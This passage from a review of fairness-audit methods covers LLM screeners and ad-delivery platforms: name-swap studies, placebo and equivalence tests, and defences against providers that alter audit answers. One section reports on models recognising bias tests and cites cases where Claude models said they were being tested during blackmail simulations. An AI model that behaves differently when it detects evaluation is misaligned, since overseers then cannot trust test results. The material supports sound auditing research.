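Lukk gave fourteen models 600 invented appeals for charitable help with medical costs, rent or education, under names that suggested one of four races and either sex. In one task the model rated a single appeal from 1 to 5. In another it ranked several appeals by priority, and in a third it divided $10,000 among several appeals.

Minority claimants scored slightly higher than white claimants in the ratings, by 0.09 points for Black claimants, 0.06 for Hispanic claimants and 0.05 for Asian claimants. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 places behind white claimants, or about one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 places behind, though chance could explain that gap, and Black and white claimants did not detectably differ. Only the gap between Asian and white claimants clearly reversed from the ratings to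 the rankings, and the reversal was small.

Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In a transparent prompt, the appeals were identical except for the names. In a disguised prompt, the appeals differed too, so nothing marked the prompt as a test of bias. A disguised test needs careful rotation of names, as in this example with four résumés, A to D:

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
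|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, A | Black, B | Hispanic, C | Asian, D |
| 2 | Black, C | White, D | Asian, A | Hispanic, B |
| 3 | Hispanic, D | Asian, C | White, B | Black, A |
| 4 | Asian, B | Hispanic, A | Black, D | White, C |

Within one prompt, the candidates have different résumés, so the auditor can't tell what caused the ranking. Across the four prompts, each race appears once with each résumé and once in each position. The effects of résumé and position therefore cancel out when the auditor averages the results for each race.

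When the comparison was transparent, the typical model gave every claimant the same amount in every prompt that varied race or sex. When it was disguised, the typical model split the money equally in 2% of the prompts that varied race and 28% of those that varied sex. The average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women from $25 to $102.

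Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps, ignoring their direction. On this measure, even a fair model would show a gap above zero by chance, unless it split the money equally. Race and sex also mattered much less than the reason for the request. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused it.

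### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5. The main tests used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, under the same 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked profiles in groups of four.

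Before collecting any data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in three domains and three formats. None of the 36 differences remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. These were the results for Black and white job applicants, where a positive number favours Black applicants:

| Format | Gap | 95% interval |
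|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Place in a ranking of four | +0.008 places | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The models may still have had preferences. The rating advantage for Black applicants was about half the size of the one Lukk found, and it was similar in lending, at 0.045 points with an interval of 0.016 to 0.074. Either result would have been statistically significant if it had been the study's only test. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a small, consistent advantage in ratings would fit their data.

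Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect of the candidates' names. But the difference between the two effects was too uncertain to say which is really larger.

The evidence against a ranking penalty is good only for hiring. The researchers could exclude a penalty there as large as the 0.067 places that Lukk found for Asian claimants, but only for Black applicants and only after adding 12,000 more ranked candidates. They decided to add these candidates after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, the study could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so it could have missed a penalty of the size that Lukk found.

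Other differences between the two studies might explain the missing reversal. Vohra and Ravikiran let models rank candidates as equal, but say the earlier audits forced an order. They also ran Lukk's appeals through their five models and got gaps in the same directions as the original, but the intervals included zero. Their study therefore supports the claim that the reversal doesn't extend to hiring more strongly than the claim that an audit's design matters more than race.

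### Adding the details of a real job

Both of these studies used short, bare prompts. An employer's real prompt usually includes more detail, and Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that the extra details can produce a gap. They gave models information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate.

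With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the realistic prompts, the gaps were as large as 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

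The details interacted in hard-to-predict ways. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's text caused the gap, but deleting those phrases left it about the same size.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Changing the name changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of them.

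Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, which a real prompt would normally include, and the models they tested are now old. Their study doesn't conflict with Vohra and Ravikiran's newer results, which came from minimal prompts with reasoning turned off wherever possible. An auditor who wants to know how an employer's screener behaves should get the employer's prompt and use it unchanged.

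### Prompts that look like bias tests

A prompt can also change the result by resembling a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to complete short texts about people with physical traits such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how likely the models were to use "he", "she" or "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender, and whether it gave an instruction, as tests usually do, or was a plain sentence for the model to continue.

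For most models, changing the prompt shifted about half of the probability from one pronoun to another. Prompts that looked more like tests made "he" less likely and "they" more likely. Making the topic of gender more obvious in two published bias tests changed the scores and sometimes reversed their direction.

Part of this shift is unsurprising, because one prompt asked for the first "word" that came to mind and another asked for the first "gendered pronoun". Gao and Kreiss also do not conclude that the models know when someone is testing them. A model trained on many texts about gender bias could simply have learned that "they" is common in such contexts.

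The size of the shift in pronoun use depended on how it was measured. Counting the pronouns a model chose usually produced larger shifts than comparing their probabilities. For example, if the probability of "he" falls from 51% to 49% and the probability of "they" rises from 49% to 51%, a model that always picks the more likely word switches from always choosing "he" to always choosing "they".

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

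To measure recognition directly, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. They asked in two ways. One was a multiple-choice question whose options included a test of fairness or demographic bias. The other let the model answer in its own words. The table gives the share of answers that called the request a fairness or bias test, and how often the models ranked all four candidates equally:

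| What the four candidates had | Multiple choice | Own words | All ranked equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, names of different races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% | 0% |

The multiple-choice question probably suggested the answer to the models, because it produced a rate of 74% even for prompts in which every name came from the same group and there was no demographic comparison to recognise. The answers in the models' own words are more believable and suggest that disguising the test usually works. But a model might not mention a suspicion unless asked, so the true rate could lie between the rates from the two kinds of question.

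Other ways of measuring whether models recognize tests are also fragile. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had 37 open models judge whether conversations came from tests or from ordinary use. A model's score was how often it rated a test as more test-like than an ordinary conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 71%, compared with 82% for people. When the format of the prompts no longer revealed their purpose, the best score fell to 62% and several models did no better than chance.

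*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found the same problem in a method that reads a model's internal activity. A classifier trained to tell test questions from ordinary requests flagged 94.5% of the ordinary requests as tests after a language model rewrote them in a test format, such as multiple choice. Training it on test questions and ordinary requests in both formats reduced this error to 7.2%. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of test recognition and its effects. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant, so a model's score on one measure does little to predict its scores on the others.

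Developers also worry that models can recognise tests for things other than bias. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which omits the full results of simulations of blackmail and other extreme acts. The model had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in the simulations to be representative.

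A clean result from a transparent bias test shows only that the model treats identical applications alike when they are presented side by side. The model may do so because it recognises a test, because training taught it how to answer prompts of this kind, or simply because equal treatment is the right answer. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models also ranked candidates equally when the only difference was a hobby. This favours the last explanation but doesn't rule out the others, because the models called those prompts bias tests just as often.

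An obvious bias test is still useful when it finds a gap. If a model ranks Greg above Jamal when their applications differ only in the name, and it could easily have declared a tie, the auditor has good evidence of bias. To support a claim of no bias, the auditor should also test candidates one at a time and in groups that disguise the comparison.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test alters something irrelevant to show how much the outputs change when no bias is involved. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) show why an auditor needs one. They tested four embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. They took the highest-ranked résumés for each job, changed one thing, and counted how many dropped out of the top group.

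Averaged over the four models and top groups of 5, 10 and 100, these changes pushed out similar shares of computer-written résumés:

| Change | Résumés that dropped out |
|---|---|
| Name suggests the other sex | 31.8% |
| Name suggests the other race | 31.7% |
| Spaces replace the line breaks | 28.0% |

Replacing a name with another from the same group had nearly the same effect as changing the apparent race or sex. For one model, mistral-embed, changing only the spacing removed 73% of the résumés from the top five. An auditor who had tested only names from different races could have mistaken this general instability for racial bias.

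A model can be both unstable and biased. When mistral-embed's top five résumés had men's names, switching to women's names pushed 63% of them out of the top five. Switching from women's names to men's pushed out only 28%. Random instability should affect both switches about equally, so the model probably also ranked résumés with women's names lower.

An auditor can make the same comparison for a screener with two sets of 1,000 pairs. Suppose swapping a white name for a Black one changes 90 decisions, of which 60 favour the white name and 30 the Black one, while swapping one white name for another changes 80 decisions, split 41 to 39. The flip rates of 9% and 8% are nearly the same, so most of the changes have nothing to do with race. But the 60 to 30 imbalance appears only when race changes, and McNemar's test on that split gives 9.3, well above the 3.84 needed for significance. The auditor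 should report both the instability and the bias.

It is difficult to choose an irrelevant change to use as a placebo. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) compares name swaps with other substitutions, such as "dedicated" for "committed", Harvard for Stanford, and an invented word for a name. It warns that universities may have social associations, and that using an invented word also removes a recognisable name. Another name from the same group is usually a better placebo because it changes the same part of the résumé.

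The simplest placebo is to submit the same input twice. Young and Matthews cite a study in which an AI agent for clinical decisions changed its action in 8.7% of repeated queries. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. So if changing a patient's race altered 15% of the agent's opioid decisions, the difference might be no more than the agent's usual variation. The auditor should measure this variation separately for each kind of decision.

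### Planted disparities

A planted disparity is a bias of known size that the auditor adds on purpose, to check that the audit can find it. Vohra and Ravikiran added four sizes of disparity to their triage rankings and ran the usual analysis:

| Size planted | Size recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
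| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates were close to the planted sizes, but the method could not distinguish the two smallest disparities from zero. The researchers acknowledge that it could find a large bias in the triage rankings but not one as small as those in dispute.

Altering saved results checks only the analysis, so it would miss an earlier fault, such as software that deletes names before the résumé reaches the model. To check the whole process, the auditor can add an instruction to a copy of the prompt, for example to take five points off any applicant named Danielle. If the audit doesn't detect this deduction, it can't be relied on to find a similar bias that the model has learned. The auditor then removes the instruction before running the real test.

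### Balanced order

An auditor who shows the model several candidates at once should vary their order, so that an advantage from being listed first isn't mistaken for racial bias. With two candidates, the auditor can reverse the order in half of the prompts. With four, the auditor can rotate the order as in the earlier table.

The order of the answer options can greatly affect a model's answers. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested twelve models, eight of which were designed to choose from fixed options and attach probabilities instead of writing text. They asked every multiple-choice question about people twice and swapped the first two options the second time. Depending on the model, this changed between 0% and 72.6% of the answers.

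They also showed the models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. In an extreme case, the probability of picking the stereotyped sentence was 1.00 in one order and 0.005 in the other. The two average about 0.50, as they would for a model with no preference. An auditor who used only one order would have reported an overwhelming preference that came entirely from the order of the sentences.

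Balancing the order removes this error from the average, but each applicant still gets only one position. A screener that strongly favours whoever comes first treats people arbitrarily even if it favours no group, so the auditor should report the position effect too.

### Several formats and wordings

Testing more than one format shows whether a finding depends on how the auditor asked. Auditors should start with the format the employer uses, because a result from ratings may not apply to a tool that ranks candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran also had their models submit decisions as commands to other software, as an automated hiring system might require, and again found no significant racial gap.

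The answer options can also affect the result. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that one commercial model, Jev, answered "unknown" to 99.5% of questions that lacked enough information to answer, but the probabilities it gave to the other options still leaned towards stereotypes. They cite another study of this class of models, in which removing the option not to answer produced confident stereotyped choices. If a real screener has to say yes or no, an audit that allows "unknown" could miss its bias.

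Changing the wording can introduce new mistakes. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their rating instructions, one version seemed to create a penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants. The cause was a fault in how they had assigned names, which left the applications with Black names weaker in that part of the study. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. Comparing the same applications under both wordings reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

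A similar fault can arise when an auditor pairs 40 names with 12 résumés by cycling through both lists. Both numbers are divisible by four, so the first résumé is paired only with the 1st, 5th, 9th name and so on. If the names repeat in the order white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, every copy of that résumé gets a white name. The auditor can catch this by counting how often each group appears with each résumé, both in the full dataset and in every subset.

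### Bounding a result of no difference

If an audit finds no statistically significant gap, there may be no gap, or the audit may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test separates these possibilities. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap. The usual method, two one-sided tests, concludes that the gap is within the margin only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the gap is within it.

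Suppose an auditor sets a margin of 2 percentage points for a screener whose decisions differ in 6% of pairs. Three audits of different sizes could all find a gap of 0.5 points:

| Pairs | Favour the man | Favour the woman | 90% interval for the gap | Significant? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 13 | 11 | −1.5 to 2.5 | No | Not established |
| 4,000 | 130 | 110 | −0.1 to 1.1 | No | Yes |
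| 40,000 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

The first two audits have the same non-significant gap, but only the second gives reason to believe that any bias is small. The third detects a real gap and shows that it is smaller than the margin.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this approach for regulatory audits because it puts the burden of proof on the company. A small, noisy audit is unlikely to find anything with an ordinary significance test, which benefits the company, whereas a system can't pass an equivalence test with too little data.

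The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or they could widen it to fit whatever the audit found. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its own data and describes them only as limits on how large an effect could be. It calls one result inconclusive because the interval was too wide.

The reason for choosing a margin also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran set theirs at 0.090 rating points because Lukk had found an advantage of that size for Black claimants. Their data put the hiring gap below 0.084 points, which shows that it was smaller than Lukk's. Whether a gap of 0.084 points is small enough to ignore depends on how many applicants have scores near the cutoff.

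An audit can also establish equivalence for one output and not another. In Young and Matthews's test of pain treatment, every difference in pain ratings was within a margin of one point, but the results for opioid decisions were too uncertain to establish equivalence. The researchers therefore reported "no detected difference" in opioid decisions rather than equal treatment.

Even a well-bounded result applies only to the system the auditor tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a model whose pattern of bias had changed significantly a year later, although the provider still offered it under the same name. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring models. The auditor should date the result, keep the test materials, and rerun the placebo and paired tests whenever the model changes.

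## Auditing a company's live system from outside

The checks described so far work only if the auditor can submit whatever queries a test needs. Companies that run social networks, search engines and advertising systems rarely allow this, so outsiders have to collect evidence from the live service that the public uses.

Sandvig and colleagues recount an early case. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents tended to pick the first flight on the list, so American chose sorting rules that favoured its own flights. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives, and the government investigated. American's president told Congress that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 regulators required SABRE to disclose its ranking criteria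 to anyone who asked.

### Five ways to collect evidence

Sandvig and colleagues compared five methods in 2014. Head and Metaxa still list the same five in *AI Auditing*, the slides for a 2026 university course.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reads the program | Which rules the company wrote | Results also depend on the data |
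| User survey | Asks users what they saw, or records it in their browsers | What real users receive | Users differ in many ways, so the cause is unclear |
| Scraping | Runs a script that requests many pages | What the site shows in response to those requests | Often breaks the site's terms |
| Automated test accounts | Programs fake users that differ in one trait | Whether that trait changes the output | Requires deception |
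| Recruited users | Pays or asks people to carry out set tasks | How the platform answers real people who do the same thing | Cost and recruitment |

Reddit's experience suggests that code review can be inconclusive. The site published most of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed about what part of it did. They had to feed in data and look at the results to find out. Reddit also kept a piece of the code secret because spammers could have used it to manipulate the rankings.

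Surveys depend on people's memory and honesty. Sandvig and colleagues mention survey questions that up to half of respondents answered wrongly. A browser extension that saves each page solves this problem, but many people won't share their medical or financial searches.

Scraping works well for public information. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix pages one after another and found that the company sorted films into 76,897 narrow genres. But a scraper only records what the site shows, and the auditor can't tell what caused a pattern without varying something at random.

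Automated test accounts come closest to a paired test. They also let an auditor study traits that people are reluctant to disclose, such as HIV status or poverty. The accounts' false activity could affect what real users see, though probably not much on a large platform.

Sandvig and colleagues preferred to recruit users. People in ten countries could each run the same search and save the results, without lying to anyone. Volunteers can also act as secret shoppers, searching for things they don't need.

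Users sometimes find problems without an auditor. Head and Metaxa describe TikTok users who noticed racial and gender biases in a filter that redraws photos as manga. Such reports are useful leads, but people are more likely to post strange results than ordinary ones, so auditors can't use them to estimate how common a problem is.

### Legal risks

In 2014 the main legal obstacle in the United States was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Website owners could argue that anyone who broke their terms of service was unauthorised. One of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. A court had recently sentenced Andrew Auernheimer to three and a half years in prison for collecting data from a public AT&T website. An appeals court later threw out the conviction because prosecutors had tried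 him in the wrong state.

Two later rulings reduced this risk. Sandvig and other researchers sued the government, and in 2020 a federal district court held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence plate database had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court did not decide whether written terms alone can make access unauthorised.

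Recruiting real users reduces the legal risk, but companies can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's accounts. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political ads that volunteers saw.

### Personalisation, timing and competing advertisers

A live platform responds to many things besides the trait an auditor wants to test. Suppose an auditor creates one account for a man and one for a woman, and the woman's account receives fewer ads for executive jobs. If her account clicked on a shoe ad on its first day, the platform may have responded to that click instead of her sex. The auditor needs many accounts of each sex with the same browsing history and, as a placebo test, some pairs of accounts of the same sex.

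Timing can also create a gap. If an auditor advertises a nursing job in the morning, when 60% of the people online are women, and an engineering job in the evening, when 45% are, the share of women in the two audiences will differ by 15 percentage points even if the platform ignores sex. Running both ads at once removes this difference.

Competition between advertisers is harder to notice. Platforms auction each ad slot, so if other companies bid more to reach women, a job ad with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for slots shown to women. An earlier study by Lambrecht and others found that Facebook showed ads for science and technology careers to more men than women, even though women were more likely to click on them. The researchers suspected the reason was that women were more expensive to reach.

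In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested how an ad's budget affects who sees it by running the same ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw the ad at the smallest budgets and less than 45% at the largest. An auditor who gave two job ads different budgets could mistake this effect for a bias in how Facebook matches people to jobs. Women who never see a job ad are harmed in either case, but the two causes need different remedies.

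### Who saw the ads on Facebook

Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook would show ads to different groups when the advertiser requested the same audience each time. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads as ordinary paying customers, and Facebook reported who had seen them. This method isn't on Sandvig's list.

Facebook's auction combines each bid with predictions of how likely people are to respond to the ad and how useful a particular user will find it, so the highest bidder doesn't always win. The researchers kept the budget, timing and target audience the same for all the ads they compared, so every ad faced the same competition. Any remaining difference in who saw the ads had to come from how Facebook responded to their content.

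Facebook reported viewers' sex and location but not their race. North Carolina's public voter records include race, so the researchers uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer a viewer's probable race from the viewer's location. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen areas, and the researchers could not classify those viewers by race.

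A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male, while a cosmetics ad's audience was more than 90% female. The picture caused most of this difference. With blank images and no text, the audiences were 48% and 40% male, respectively. When the researchers swapped the pictures partway through a run, the audiences switched within about an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

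This suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures instead of relying on who clicked. The researchers tested this by making pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all American adults, ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests still reached a significantly larger share of men than ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically female ones. Viewers couldn't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so software must have detected it.

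The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of jobs, linking each ad to real vacancies. These were some of the most uneven audiences:

| Job advertised | Who saw the ads |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | More than 65% women, more than 75% Black |

The evidence for differences by sex is stronger than the evidence for differences by race, because all the job ads used a list in which the white and Black voters lived in different parts of North Carolina. If taxi jobs interested people around Charlotte more than people around Raleigh, that would have looked like a racial difference. For housing ads, the researchers avoided this problem by running each ad a second time with the areas reversed.

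The share of Black viewers still ranged from 51% to more than 72%, depending on the housing ad. This gap of about 21 points is evidence that the content of the housing ads affected who saw them. The higher figure alone would be weak evidence, because a plain ad that linked to Google's home page had a similar share of Black viewers.

Ali and colleagues acknowledged that their small set of ads couldn't show how Facebook delivered job and housing ads in general. AlgorithmWatch later reproduced the results with European users (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*). There was still the bigger objection that Facebook might have shown lumber jobs to men because more men were qualified for them.

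### Separating qualifications from bias

To answer this objection, Imana and colleagues advertised pairs of jobs that needed the same qualifications but employed different shares of men and women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but about 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If fewer women in the audience had driving licences, that should have reduced the share of women shown each ad by the same amount, so a difference between the ads couldn't come from qualifications.

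The researchers ran both ads at the same time, to the same audience, on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. They repeated the experiment with different but equivalent audiences, so that neither platform could use data on who had responded the first time. LinkedIn didn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers uploaded men's names from half of North Carolina's counties and women's from the other half.

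Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a significantly larger share of men than the Instacart ad. On LinkedIn, the difference wasn't significant. The researchers also compared ads for software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales jobs at a jeweller and a car dealer. They concluded that differences in qualifications couldn't justify the skew on Facebook. They found no skew on LinkedIn.

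The LinkedIn result doesn't rule out a small skew. The smallest audiences in the study had about 340 ad views. With 340 views of each ad, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 11 percentage points, and with 3,000 views a gap of 3.6 points. Even these figures assume each view is independent, which isn't true if the same person saw an ad several times.

Facebook may also have correctly predicted that women would be more interested in Instacart. The researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to act on the ads, as an employer normally would. But being interested in a job doesn't make someone qualified for it, and a platform that relies on past interest will keep showing men the jobs that men already do. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether Title VII covers advertising platforms, and whether the platform or the advertiser is responsible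 when the advertiser chose the goal.

### What followed for Meta

The US housing department had already sued Facebook when Ali and colleagues published their study. The study bore directly on Facebook's defence, which was that the department had no evidence that the delivery system contributed to discrimination.

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a lawsuit in which the Justice Department alleged that its housing ad system discriminated by race, sex and other protected traits. The Justice Department says the settlement required Meta to stop offering a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing ads, pay a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and build a "Variance Reduction System" to reduce the disparities that its personalisation algorithms caused.

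The two sides agreed on targets for the new system in January 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the court's oversight was to last until 27 June 2026. Marketing Dive reported that the consultancy Guidehouse would check whether Meta met the targets. The fine was tiny for a company of Meta's size, but the settlement required Meta to change how it delivered ads, which no outside auditor could have forced it to do. The settlement covered housing ads, so it left the questions about job ads unresolved.

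### When the company knows about the audit

Auditors can avoid most of the legal risks by getting official access, and some laws now require companies to provide it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to certain data from very large platforms. But a company that provides access usually knows which queries come from the auditor, and the auditor may get different answers than users do.

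Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters investigation of how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched its public ad library for scams. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. This made the problem look smaller than it was, because Meta had not removed scams systematically.

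Differences can also arise when a company isn't trying to mislead anyone. Godinot and colleagues mention that Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, and that errors in a Meta dataset undermined published research. A model may also distinguish tests from ordinary use without the company intending it to.

A known test set is fragile because it takes very few altered answers to change the result. If n is the number of people in the smaller group, one altered answer can change the gap between the groups by up to 1/n. Hiding part of a gap therefore takes at least

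altered answers = (true gap − permitted gap) × n.

If 400 queries are split evenly between two groups, each altered answer changes that group's rate by half a percentage point, so two are enough to hide a one-point disparity. If the smaller group makes up only 10% of the queries, it has 40, and a single altered answer changes its rate by 2.5 points.

A larger test set raises the number of answers a company must alter to hide a gap between two groups, but not their share of the total. With 20,000 queries split evenly between the groups, hiding one percentage point of the gap takes 100 altered answers, still 0.5% of the total. Auditors therefore need a way to detect altered answers or make them less useful for hiding bias.

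### Comparing audit answers with ordinary answers

The most direct defence is to resubmit the same cases through the service that ordinary users see. The auditor can use test accounts or recruited users, provided the company can't tell these queries from normal traffic. Both sets of queries should use the same settings and run at about the same time, because personalisation or an update could also change the answers.

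Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 loan applications through the official channel and again through ordinary accounts, and 30 decisions differ. If submitting them twice through ordinary accounts also changes about 30 decisions, the system may just be inconsistent. But if 27 of the 30 applicants whose decisions differed between channels are women approved only through the official one, the auditor has strong evidence that the two channels treat women differently. The cause could still be innocent, such as an outdated model on one channel, so the auditor should ask the company before accusing it of deception.

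This defence works well for search engines and chatbots, which anyone can query. It is much harder to use with lenders and employers, because submitting invented loan applications may be illegal and real applicants can't apply hundreds of times.

### Check queries with known answers

An auditor who can make only a few such comparisons can mix the cases into the audit as check queries. The auditor already knows how the system answers them for ordinary users, so a different answer in the audit is a warning sign. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one altered answer as

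P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k,

where n is now the total number of queries, m is the number of altered answers, k is the number of check queries, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check query.

Check queries are better at exposing large deceptions than small ones. In the audit with 400 queries and two altered answers, five check queries with q = 0.8 give a detection chance of 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵ = 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. Reaching 80% would take about 400 check queries, as many as the whole audit. If the company had altered 20 answers to hide a ten-point gap, 40 check queries would be enough to reach 80%.

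Godinot and colleagues also suggest having people label the check queries. This is less reliable, because people can give the right answer but not the answer the system would normally give, so an unaltered system that makes a mistake would look as though it had been altered.

### Knowledge that the company doesn't have

Human labels are more useful for judging the answers as a whole. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor collect a private set of cases with known correct answers, submit them and count the errors. Altering answers to close a gap between groups usually makes some correct answers wrong, so if the system makes many more errors than a good model should, the auditor suspects that the answers are not genuine.

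The auditor has to keep the data private. The researchers prove that a company can always find answers that are both plausible and fair if it knows what the auditor will accept as plausible. A public benchmark therefore offers no protection, however large it is.

When the task is difficult, a company can still deceive an auditor who uses private data. Suppose honest models get between 18% and 22% of answers wrong, so the auditor accepts any error rate up to 22%. A company whose model gets 18% wrong can add 40 errors in 1,000 queries and stay within that limit. If the two groups are the same size, those errors are enough to hide a gap of eight percentage points between them.

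Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on census records, where models predicted whether people had jobs, and on photographs of celebrities, where models predicted traits such as smiling. The simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, often the model's entire bias. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 cases to as many as 5,000, the amount a company could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings, detecting smiles. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models all had similar error rates and extra errors stood out. In the other three, some bias remained hidden even in the largest audits.

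The method also depends on the correct answers differing between groups. If they don't differ, the chance of detection in the researchers' mathematical model is zero, because the auditor already expects answers that look fair. The auditor also has to set the error limit high enough to avoid accusing an honest company whose model is mediocre.

### Hiding the test inside a larger set

Godinot and colleagues instead prevent the company from learning which cases count:

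1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that would no longer match if the company changed its answers.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of the cases and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample.

Step 3 uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an item from a database without revealing which one. Suppose the company's answers to four cases are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the fourth. The auditor encrypts each number in the list 0, 0, 0, 1 and sends the encrypted list to the company. The company multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds the results, which this kind of encryption allows without decrypting anything. The total is (1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1,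 the fourth answer, which only the auditor can decrypt.

In the researchers' measurements, each retrieval took about a millisecond for a 128-kilobyte database and 3.6 seconds for one of 8 gigabytes. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a company that wants to keep its model secret.

When the auditor picks test cases secretly, a company that wants to hide a gap has to allow for chance. Suppose the true gap is 15 points and the limit is 10. If the company knows the 400 test cases, split evenly between two groups, it can guarantee a pass by altering 10 answers (2.5%). Now suppose the auditor secretly picks 200 cases per group from 2,000 candidates, half from each group. If the company lowers the gap among the candidates to exactly 10 points, it will pass only about half the time. With approval rates near 50%, it must lower the gap to about 6.2 points for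 an 80% chance of passing, which takes 88 altered answers (4.4%). With 20 check queries and q = 0.8, the extra alterations raise the chance of catching the company from 33% to 51%.

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets and calculated how many answers a company would have to alter to hide half of its gap. These are three of their seven results:

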